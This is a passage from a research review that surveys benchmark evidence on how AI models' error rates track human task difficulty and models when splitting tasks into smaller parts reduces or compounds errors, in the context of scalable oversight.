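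Even if we knew exactly how long each task takes people, those times would leave much of the variation in model success unexplained. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Where stronger agents fail

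A common view is that models master basic skills first and then fail only at more advanced ones. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, offer some support for this. Their company, Surge AI, built a simulated online shop for computer parts, with customers, orders and support tickets, and gave AI agents 150 customer-support tasks. The best agent in December 2025, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them.

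Ritchie and colleagues read through the failures and arranged the skills they required in five levels: using tools correctly, planning, adapting when a plan fails, keeping to the facts of the situation, and common-sense reasoning. Weaker models mostly failed at the first two levels. Stronger models had largely mastered these and failed mostly at the last two, though even the strongest still made occasional mistakes with basic tools. The researchers give examples but no counts of failures per level, and they derived the order of the levels from the same failures it is meant to explain.

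Tasks at a higher level in this hierarchy are not necessarily harder for people. In one top-level failure, a customer wanted a refund for a package that had already arrived, and GPT-5 didn't recognise the request as a return. Most shop assistants would find recognising a return easier than writing a correct database query, which belongs to the lowest level. As models improved, some failures may have moved towards tasks that people find easier.

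### Puzzles that all three people solved

Dutch word puzzles allow a question-by-question comparison between people and the most recent models. In *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026), each puzzle gives three clues to different meanings of one word. For example, the answer to clues describing a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession is *advocaat*, which is the surname of a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and the Dutch word for a lawyer. Three native speakers attempted each of 200 puzzles and solved 54% on average. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, solved 88.8% at its highest reasoning setting.

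Van Noord and Voors grouped the puzzles by how many of the three people had solved them. The table gives error rates, calculated from their accuracy figures and averaged over all six orders of the clues.

| Model | All 3 people solved it | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.2% | 58.5% | 66.7% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 12.6% | 24.2% | 36.5% | 53.5% |
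| GPT-5.6 Sol, most reasoning | 4.7% | 6.6% | 9.6% | 27.5% |

Errors rise with human difficulty in every row. The study doesn't report how closely human and model success correlate on individual puzzles, but it does correlate each with features of the puzzles. Puzzles with more common answer words were easier for models (a correlation of 0.45) and for people (0.34), as were puzzles with clues from more widely read Wikipedia pages (0.25 and 0.28). Clue length had little correlation with success for either. Familiarity seems to make these puzzles easier for both, which helps explain why puzzles that are harder for people also tend to be harder for models.

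The table also differs from the 2024 findings in showing improvement on easy tasks. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the most reasoning, errors fell by 78% on the puzzles that everybody solved and by 60% on those that nobody solved. Reasoning alone accounts for a good part of the improvement on easy puzzles, since turning it on cut Sol's errors on the easiest ones from 12.6% to 4.7%.

The remaining 4.7% is only a rough estimate of the error floor. The easiest group has only 57 puzzles, so the figure amounts to fewer than three puzzles' worth of errors. Some of those puzzles were probably not that easy, because a puzzle that 80% of people can solve has about an even chance of being solved by three people in a row. Some of Sol's errors also came from the test's limit on how much text the model could produce, including its reasoning. In one run through all 200 puzzles, seven of its 25 real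 mistakes were cases where it reached the limit before giving an answer.

### Evidence from culture, grading and physics

Some recent tests show higher error rates on the easier questions. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual set of questions about local cultures, defines a question as easy if the answer is cultural common sense and as hard if it needs obscure historical, linguistic or institutional knowledge. Eight models averaged 54.7 on the easy and medium questions together and 38.9 on the hard ones. One reason for the low score on the easier questions may be that what everybody in a region knows can be rare in a model's training data. The combined average doesn't show how models did on the easy questions alone.

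Grading provides the clearest case in which a task's difficulty for people did not predict its difficulty for models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combines the results of many studies in which models scored pupils' short written answers. It found no reliable relation between how closely two human graders agreed on an exam question and how closely a model agreed with human graders on it. Models had trouble with some questions that people graded consistently, particularly when the models had to work out the meaning of badly written answers.

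This matters for scalable oversight because grading a short answer is close to what a judge does at a leaf of a decomposition. But disagreement between graders is an unusual measure of difficulty. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* points out that it may reflect a vague marking scheme rather than a hard judgement. The estimated relation was also uncertain, so the study could have missed a moderate one.

Faults in benchmarks of hard questions can make error rates seem to rise more steeply with difficulty than they do. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), for which physicists audited six benchmarks, found that faults in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the models' apparent errors in the cases they checked. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of each set in at least one of four attempts. That measure is generous, because a leaf in a decomposition tree usually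 gets only one attempt. Still, comparing corrected easy questions with uncorrected hard ones would exaggerate the effect of difficulty.

### Do models fail on easy tasks as often as on hard ones?

None of these studies supports the general claim that models fail equally often on easy and hard tasks, and most contradict it. Zhou and colleagues write that "there is no difficulty range for which errors are improbable", but their correlations show errors rising with difficulty almost everywhere. Failure rates are closest to equal in models that fail nearly everything. Fietje 2 Instruct, a small Dutch model in the study by van Noord and Voors, got 89.5% of the easiest puzzles wrong and 95.7% of the hardest. The grading result leaves open the possibility that how hard people find a task doesn't predict model errors at all for some kinds of judgement, but it doesn't show that error rates are the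 same on easy and hard items.

Within one kind of task, errors usually rise with difficulty. Across different kinds of task, no single measure of difficulty predicts error rates well, and ADeLe's 18 scales together predict them only partly. Whether better models also make fewer errors on easy tasks seems to depend on the models and the task. GPT-4 was not clearly better than its predecessor on most of the easy questions of 2024, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol made far fewer errors than GPT-4.1 on easy puzzles.

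These studies provide the least evidence about the floor, the error rate that remains on even the easiest tasks, although it matters most for large decomposition trees. The best evidence that the floor can be very low is the perfect scores that Vendrow and colleagues recorded on the simplest arithmetic. On most of their fifteen cleaned benchmarks, however, no model from early 2025 got everything right. None of these studies includes a comparably large and clean test of easy tasks for models from late 2026.

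## Simple tasks that strong models get wrong, and why

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published on 24 November 2026, tested 18 models, including some of the newest, on 544 elementary questions. Some questions were in text and some had pictures. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

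The questions come in families of four, an original and three variations. Kelly and colleagues also scored whole families, which a model passes only if it succeeds consistently on the related questions. The top five models averaged 85.8% on this score. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best result was 92.4%, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The drop from single-question scores is roughly what independent errors would produce, since a model that answers 97% of questions correctly would get four in a row right with probability $0.97^4 \approx 0.89$.

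Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. An earlier test of vision gave far worse results.

### Counting fields and following ropes

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a set of 17 visual tasks that require a person to keep looking back at the picture. Some involve counting things, such as separate patches of grassland in an aerial photo. Others involve following a tangled rope and listing the labels along it, or finding the differences between two panels. A program first drew each picture from exact geometry, which fixed the right answer, and an image generator then turned the drawing into a realistic photo. Each task has five pictures, 85 in all.

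Three people answered 96.1% correctly on average, in about 34 seconds per picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, answered 10.6% and got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks. Zhang and colleagues also let three models write and run their own image-processing code:

| | Without tools | With code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
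| Three people | 96.1% | not tested |

Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest lifted its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly 100 times the cost per picture. At the lowest setting, it scored no better with the picture than without it. Models undercounted by more as the number of items to count grew. On three of the tracing tasks, they usually went wrong within the first two steps, and no model completed any path.

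Code helped most on comparisons, which a program can reduce to measurement. It often failed on realistic textures, and the models then did not detect the failure. In one maze, the code classified a shadowed hedge as a corridor, and the model accepted the resulting path, although a glance at the picture would have shown it was wrong. A model judging the output would have the same problem, because checking the output takes the same ability as doing the task.

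The scores are low partly because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks so that no short description of a picture contains the answer. The scores show a severe weakness in one kind of visual task, but most pictures that people ask models about are less demanding.

Newer models have improved on some visual tasks. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, AI agents turn about 20 photos of an apartment into a floor plan. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon matched the human score of 0.586, while GPT-5.5 ranked well below it. But people find floor plans hard too, so we can't tell from this result whether Gemini 4 Carbon can do visual tasks they find easy, such as following a rope.

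Other simple visual errors persisted into the autumn. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), published in October, shows a library shelf with visible gaps and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would, but Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each got this wrong in all three tries. An error that recurs on every attempt at the same question, as this one did, is called systematic.

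### Walking to the car wash

Models can also get text questions wrong when the answer is obvious to people. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Four chat assistants recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time.

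Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that even a correct answer proves little. A model may say "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it tends to choose the more cautious option. To separate the two, they wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions. In one version of each pair an unstated requirement decides the answer, and in the other a small edit removes it. One edit, for instance, replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people judged each version, and Li and colleagues fixed the pairs before any model saw them. They then tested ten models as they stood in July 2026. These are some of the results:

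| | Missed the requirement when it applied | Acted on it when it didn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20% | 39% |
| Human raters | 4% | 10% |

By this measure, every model was more likely to act on an absent requirement than to miss a real one, so the famous error was no longer the more common one. Li and colleagues kept only the pairs on which raters mostly agreed, which makes the human figures optimistic. Even so, DeepSeek V4 Pro told the two versions apart slightly better than the raters did.

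Models still made the original error on questions where an object has to be at the destination. They missed 27% of these requirements, compared with 0% to 8% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model answered "drive" only 46% of the time.

A harder test uses impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and adds irrelevant figures that make them look like calculation problems. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave 1,145 of these tasks to 12 models. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, identified the problem and declined to go ahead in only 54.8% of cases. Models did worse as the number of irrelevant figures rose. Some recognised the problem but went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, did this on 44% of the questions.

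Instructions that correct an error when used alone can fail inside a longer prompt. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the car-wash question in February 2026, with 20 trials per prompt. The model never answered the bare question correctly, but it was right 85% of the time when the prompt made it set out the situation and the task before choosing an action. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the later Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials when given the same instructions alone, but when they were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, it was right 0% of the time with one and 30% with the other.

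Wu and colleagues also found that scores rose considerably when the prompt included a sentence telling the model to check feasibility first. But Jo and Wu's team both used only questions with a hidden problem, so a prompt that made a model suspicious of every question would also have raised its score. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models with their paired questions. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model reliably improved the model's ability to tell the two versions of a question apart, by 4 percentage points.

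The same bias can affect a model that grades answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers using notes that described the hidden requirement. When the requirement no longer applied, the grader marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without the notes, its verdicts matched the known right answers every time.

### Common words that models miss

In the Spelling Bee, a daily *New York Times* puzzle, players get seven letters and list as many words of four or more letters as they can, using one compulsory letter in every word. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 58 puzzles from June and July 2025, each with results from 10,000 players. They ran the models in 39 set-ups, which varied in whether and how long the models reasoned.

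Players found "data" 91% of the time, while the models missed it 94% of the time. "Loll", "papa" and "illicit" showed similar gaps. The models' average mostly reflects weaker models, since 30 of the 39 set-ups used versions of Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters. But the stronger models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, can't have done well on "data" either. The word was available in five puzzles, and the models found it in only about 12 of 195 attempts. Even if all 12 successes came from the two stronger models, they would have missed it in about 33 of their 45 attempts.

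The human figures come from people who choose to play and can look up hints about the remaining words. Leaving a word out of a long list also differs from answering a direct question wrongly, since any of these models could presumably confirm that "data" is a word.

The study includes no models larger or newer than those of 2025. The Dutch puzzles in the previous section suggest that such gaps have since narrowed but not closed.

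### An irrelevant paragraph in an economics exam

In the fourth case, the problems are hard for most people, but models sometimes rate them as easy. In *Wrong and More Confident* (August 2026), Akimitsu gave 38 models 60 graduate microeconomics problems. Each problem had a second version with an added passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but didn't change the solution. Models answered 58.7% of the original problems correctly, and the added passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points.

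Each model had separately rated the difficulty of every problem from 1 to 10. The passage cut accuracy from 66.6% to 49.0% on the quarter of problems each model rated easiest, and from 38.1% to 32.0% on the quarter it rated hardest. These are relative drops of about 26% and 16%.

Part of this difference arises because irrelevant text can't lower a model's score on a problem it never solves. Models never solved 42% of the problems they rated hardest, compared with 14% of those they rated easiest. When Akimitsu excluded every problem that a model solved less than half the time without the passage, the link between rated difficulty and damage shrank by half and was no longer statistically significant. The finding that irrelevant text hurts models is therefore much better supported than the finding that it hurts them most on easy problems. The experiment also compares models with themselves,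 so it doesn't show whether the same passages would have misled economics students.

The wrong answers looked normal, which is the most troubling result for a judge. On the versions that asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the stated reasoning in 85.9% of responses without the passage and 84.6% with it. A reader who checked only whether the reasoning supported the answer would rarely have noticed a difference.

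### Right answers that are unlikely as text

Language models are first trained to predict the next word, and this may still affect them on tasks where the likelihood of a text should make no difference. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted from this that models would do better when the right answer is likely text, even if a fixed rule determines it. One of their tests used a simple cipher that moves every letter a set number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the correct answer was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

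Training for reasoning made the effect smaller. In a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview of OpenAI's o1 from September 2024. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely. They also compared common tasks with rare variants, such as sorting words alphabetically and in reverse. The model sorted about equally well in both orders until the lists became harder, when it did better in alphabetical order. Even where accuracy was equal, rare variants sometimes took far more reasoning. The model correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, but used many more steps than it did for first letters.

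This is good evidence for a cause, because McCoy and colleagues predicted the pattern and then varied the likelihood of the answer while keeping the rule the same. But the evidence is old, since o1-preview is more than two years behind current models. Tuck and Verma suggest the same explanation for errors on "data" and "loll", whose letter patterns are unusual, but they proposed it after seeing which words the models missed and didn't test it.

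### Text that arrives in chunks

People often blame tokenisation for language models' spelling mistakes. Before a model receives a text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are often several letters long, so the model doesn't get the individual letters directly.

The Spelling Bee results offer little support for this explanation. No model's final answer included a word with a forbidden letter, which would be surprising if models had no access to spelling. Tuck and Verma also tested whether words made of more tokens were harder. Among the Qwen3 models, which all split words into tokens the same way, the number of tokens did not predict difficulty after accounting for the number of letters (a correlation of −0.004). Longer words were harder for models, but apparently not because they were split into more tokens.

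The test shows that the number of token splits doesn't explain the misses. But every model in the comparison works with tokens, so a model that read single letters might still find more words. Tokenisation also can't explain the car-wash or economics failures, which don't depend on spelling.

### Irrelevant details that outweigh the requirement

For the car-wash question, Li and colleagues measured how much the distance influences the answer. They used seven open-weight models, whose internal probabilities researchers can read directly, and calculated

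$$s(d) = \ln p(\text{walk}) - \ln p(\text{drive})$$

for distances $d$ from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A positive score means that the model prefers walking. They repeated this for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. If the models had treated the car's presence as a requirement, the car-wash score would have been negative at every distance. Instead, it followed the coffee-shop score with a roughly constant shift:

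$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

The shift $\delta$ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 across models, so the need to bring the car made driving more likely, but a short distance could outweigh it. Six of the seven models preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer at every distance. It handled the requirement as the others did, but it had only a weak preference for walking, with a score of 0.9 even for coffee 10 metres away. Its shift of −2.5 was therefore enough to bring the score to about −1.6, which means "drive".

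Li and colleagues took these scores at the point of answering, with no reasoning beforehand, so they may not describe models that reason first. In the economics exam, the added passage lowered results even in models that reason by default. Their results fell by 11.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 in models with no reasoning mode, a difference that chance could explain. Because Akimitsu changed only the passage, the experiment shows that irrelevant text causes errors, but not what happens inside the model.

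Many of these failures probably don't come from missing knowledge. Wu and colleagues took cases in which four models had mentioned the obstacle but complied anyway, and asked about the obstacle on its own. More than 90% of the answers were correct. Because the models had already mentioned the obstacle in these cases, the result is weaker evidence about cases where they showed no sign of noticing it.

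### Intermediate results that are only roughly right

A model might also fail because it calculates some intermediate quantity only approximately. Researchers rarely know which quantities a task requires in a large model, so Tsiokos built a small game in which the required quantities are known exactly (*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, October 2026).

Each round shows a board with four weights placed in five slots. Only the total weight in the first slot matters. A total of up to 12 units makes the board low, 24 or more makes it high, and anything between makes it neutral. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. With the switch off, the next board is low, neutral or high with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. With the switch on, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The network has to predict these probabilities.

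Small networks trained on this game made almost no error on average. But Tsiokos also tested them on specially constructed sequences, where the largest error was about 0.25, measured as half the sum of the differences between predicted and true probabilities. That is the distance between the two sets of probabilities above:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\left|\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{1}{4}\right| + 0 + \left|\tfrac{1}{4}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|\right) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

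So in the worst cases the networks were as wrong as if they had the switch in the opposite position.

The misread boards clustered near the cutoffs of 12 and 24, as expected if the networks had only a rough estimate of the total. Only 930 of the 24,435 possible boards lie within one unit of a cutoff, so the average error can be low even when errors on particular boards are large. Giving the networks the exact total as well cut the misread boards to at most two, provided each possible total had its own input. Some prediction errors remained even then, so rough totals explain only part of the problem.

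These networks are tiny and of an older type than today's language models, and Tsiokos leaves larger systems for later work. The study shows one way uneven competence can arise, but it doesn't show that this mechanism causes the failures on tasks about ropes or car washes.

### Examples chosen because models fail

A natural objection is that these cases tell us little about how often models fail on easy tasks, because people collect them only when models fail. Suppose a model got one easy question in 1,000 wrong. Someone who tried a million questions could publish about 1,000 failures, and the model would score close to zero on a test made up of them.

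Several of these studies selected examples that models get wrong. Wu and colleagues kept questions that defeated a strong model and rewrote those it handled well, and they say their test doesn't estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly for "Shock Value", their term for how surprising it would be if a leading model failed. Tuck and Verma picked out "data" and "loll" from 2,007 different words. Across all the words, models missed more of the ones people found hard, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.42.

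The objection applies less to the paired car-wash questions and the economics exam. Li and colleagues started from a famous failure, but chose their pairs by human agreement, without looking at the models' answers. Akimitsu's estimate compares two versions of the same problem, so it doesn't depend on finding problems that models get wrong. Other irrelevant passages might have a larger or smaller effect, though.

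Later success on the same examples is also hard to interpret, because developers can train on examples that become well known. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a forum post about models such as Claude 3.7 and o3-mini, goes further and argues that such failures are strong evidence of a basic inability to generalise, and that later success on the same examples would be no evidence against it. In one example, GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution to a sliding puzzle as the shortest possible, when 15 moves were enough. Discounting later success may be fair for those examples, but success on new ones of the same kind should count. Neither result would establish the error rate on ordinary easy questions, because measuring that requires a sample chosen without regard to whether models get the questions right.

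Selected examples can still show that the lowest error rate models reach on some kind of task is above zero, and that an error recurs. Such examples matter more when someone has a reason to look for them, as a dishonest debater does.

### Would splitting a task produce such questions?

None of these studies took its questions from a decomposition, so we can only compare their questions with the leaves a split would probably produce. In the earlier code review example, most leaves look like ordinary easy work. Checking whether one database query handles user input safely is a short task involving a common pattern. Checking whether any other code calls a deleted function requires an exhaustive search, as ActiveVision's counting tasks do, but a text search can usually settle it. Leaves that depend on a wiring diagram or a medical scan would be much more like ActiveVision's tasks.

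Splitting a task into queries resembles the Spelling Bee, because someone has to list all the queries before anyone can check them. At its best setting, GPT-5-mini found only 68% of the available words, though 89% of the words it listed were valid. If a model split tasks in the same way, most of its queries would be sound but some would be missing, and a judge who looked only at the listed queries wouldn't know any were missing.

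Splitting the question could also cause the car-wash failure. Someone might divide it into leaves that ask how long the walk takes, how long the drive takes and what the fuel costs. Even if every leaf is answered correctly, someone combining the answers would conclude that walking is better, because no leaf covers whether the car has to be there. Irrelevant text, by contrast, might do less damage in a tree, since a short leaf has less room for it, but only if whoever writes the leaf can tell which details matter.

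Tasks whose correct answer is unlikely may be the hardest to avoid. If seven of eight queries handle input safely, the likely answer for the eighth is "safe". The cipher experiments suggest that models would make more errors if the eighth were unsafe, though nobody tested this on code. An error rate measured mostly on safe queries would then understate how often models miss the unsafe one, which the review is meant to catch.

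## When splitting a task reduces errors and when it adds them

Splitting a task gives a model smaller parts, each of which it is less likely to get wrong, but also more parts to get wrong. Whether splitting reduces errors overall depends on how fast the error rate falls as tasks shrink.

### How fast errors have to fall

Let $D$ be the size of a task, measured in something that adds up, such as steps or minutes of human work. Let $e(x)$ be the chance that a model gets a part of size $x$ wrong. If someone cuts the task into $n$ equal parts and every part must be right, the expected number of wrong parts is

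$$E(n) = n\,e(D/n)$$

Splitting pays if this is lower than $e(D)$, the chance of an error on the whole task. A part with a tenth of the size must therefore have less than a tenth of the error rate. Suppose that error grows as some power of size, $e(x) = cx^p$. Then

$$E(n) = n\,c\left(\frac{D}{n}\right)^p = cD^p\,n^{1-p}$$

If error is proportional to size ($p = 1$), $n$ drops out and splitting doesn't change the total number of errors. Ten parts produce a tenth as many errors as the whole if error grows with the square of size, but about three times as many if it grows with the square root. Splitting therefore reduces errors only if the error rate falls more than proportionally as tasks get smaller, and most of the studies in the earlier sections show only that smaller tasks have lower error rates.

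An error floor adds a cost for every part, however small. Take $e(x) = f + ax^2$, where $f$ is the floor and $a$ determines how quickly errors rise with size. The expected number of wrong parts becomes

$$E(n) = nf + \frac{aD^2}{n}$$

The first term grows with the number of parts and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of parts:

$$f - \frac{aD^2}{n^2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n^* = D\sqrt{\frac{a}{f}}$$

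The table shows the results for $D = 10$ and $a = 0.003$ with floors of 0.2% and 2%. These numbers are invented for illustration. The calculation assumes perfect splitting, meaning that right parts always give a right whole and nobody makes a mistake in dividing the task or combining the answers. It also assumes that nobody finds and repairs a wrong part.

| Parts | Expected errors, 0.2% floor | All parts right | Expected errors, 2% floor | All parts right |
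|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.302 | 70% | 0.320 | 68% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 92% | 0.155 | 85% |
| 12 | 0.049 | 95% | 0.265 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.203 | 82% | 2.003 | 13% |

The best choice is 12 parts with the low floor and four with the high floor. With the high floor, splitting the task into more than 15 parts produces more expected errors than leaving it whole.

The best size for a part is $D/n^* = \sqrt{f/a}$, which doesn't depend on the size of the task. A task ten times as large needs ten times as many parts and will contain ten times as many errors. Under these assumptions, splitting until every leaf is trivial causes more errors than stopping at the best size.

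The columns for "all parts right" use the compounding formula. If each of $n$ parts has an error rate $e$ and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is $(1-e)^n$. For 100 parts at a 1% error rate, this is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Unlike the expected number of errors, this formula requires independence. If errors tend to occur together, they fall in fewer trees, so the chance of a fully correct tree is higher. When error rates are large, the chance that everything is right is also a better measure than the expected number of errors, because one wrong part is enough to make the task fail and further errors make no difference.

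### Agents with a half-life

METR's data may contain a real example of the neutral case, in which error is proportional to size. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a simpler curve fits the data roughly as well as METR's logistic one. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains, so that success decays exponentially, as a radioactive isotope does:

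$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, and $h$ is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the half-life, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord considered that ratio of 0.25 close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data.

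Splitting a task doesn't change how often an agent with a half-life completes it. If $h$ is 60 minutes, the agent completes an hour-long task half the time. It completes each ten-minute part 89% of the time, and all six parts $0.89^6 \approx 50\%$ of the time. Ord took the good fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents of the time rarely recovered from mistakes.

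Ord later changed his mind. As Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts, Fergus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull curve, in January 2026:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^\kappa}$$

The scale $s$ sets how long an agent typically lasts. The shape $\kappa$ determines how the hazard, the rate of failure among attempts that have lasted that long, changes during a task. The hazard is constant if $\kappa$ is 1, which gives Ord's curve, and falls as the task goes on if $\kappa$ is below 1. Hamilton estimated a $\kappa$ of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded in February 2026 that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

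If the parts of a task behaved like separate short tasks on this curve, splitting it would make success less likely, because the agent would have to go through the risky early minutes again in every part. Cutting the task into $n$ parts would multiply the exponent by $n^{1-\kappa}$. With $\kappa = 0.6$ and ten parts, the factor is 2.5, and a 50% chance of success would fall to 18%.

But a curve of this shape can also arise when no task has a falling hazard. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have one of 100 minutes. An agent then completes 72% of 10-minute tasks. It also completes 25% of 100-minute tasks, because it still completes half of those with the longer half-life. An agent with a single half-life and the same score on 10-minute tasks would complete only about 4% of 100-minute tasks. The hazard seems to fall, although it is constant within every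 task and splitting any of them would change nothing. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Zhao proves that the problem is general. In a model where each task has its own difficulty, either a constant or a rising hazard within tasks can produce any logistic curve whose slope (the $\beta$ in METR's formula) is at most 1. Measuring such a curve more precisely therefore cannot show whether splitting helps.

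Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. Suppose that a task with difficulty $Z$ gives a success rate of $e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$, where $k$ is the shape within a single task. Two independent runs then both succeed with probability

$$e^{-2Z(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z\left(2^{1/k}\,t/s\right)^k}$$

Completing two tasks of length $t$ is as hard as completing one of length $2^{1/k}t$. This is double the length if the hazard is constant, more than double if it falls, and less than double if it rises. For the leading models in METR's newer data, the median estimate was only about 1.4 times the length, which suggests a rising hazard and favours splitting.

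That number makes the evidence for a rising hazard look stronger than it is. In METR's older data, all five leading models showed a rising hazard when Zhao compared runs from different batches. In the newer data only three of five did, and none of ten did when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. None of Zhao's main analyses clearly showed a falling hazard. The calculation also assumes that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. Even a reliable estimate of $k$ above 1 could mean that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people, rather than that agents deteriorate as they work. Zhao concludes that settling the question requires experiments on the same task at several lengths.

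### Repeating the same easy step

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompts supplied both the dictionary and the words to look up, so the models needed neither knowledge nor planning.

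If a model gets each step right with a constant probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps at which its chance of a perfect record falls to $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing 693. A small improvement on easy steps can make much longer tasks possible, so Sinha and colleagues warn against treating slow gains on short benchmarks as slow progress.

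Accuracy per step was not constant, though. Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the first test were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The models answered without reasoning first.

To find out why accuracy fell over many turns, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns that a model received. Even when the record was entirely correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong totals into the record. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models were less affected by length but no less affected by earlier mistakes.

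Giving each short part to a separate worker would avoid both problems. Removing the earlier turns did reduce self-conditioning. Reasoning before each answer also reduced it. Qwen3 models that reasoned this way were no worse at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, so a fresh start would help such models less.

Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single reply. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every step had the same chance of error, GPT-5's result would imply about one error per 10,000 steps. That would be a very low error rate for this kind of task, though a model that checks its sums while reasoning may make more errors and correct some before answering. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

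A fall in average performance can also hide parts of a task that don't get worse. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B without reasoning, on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to update a count, add two numbers and report whether the record's code had appeared before. In 20 runs it never got the count wrong. Errors in processing the current record stayed around 0.4% to 0.5% per step, though the data don't rule out a moderate rise. Errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

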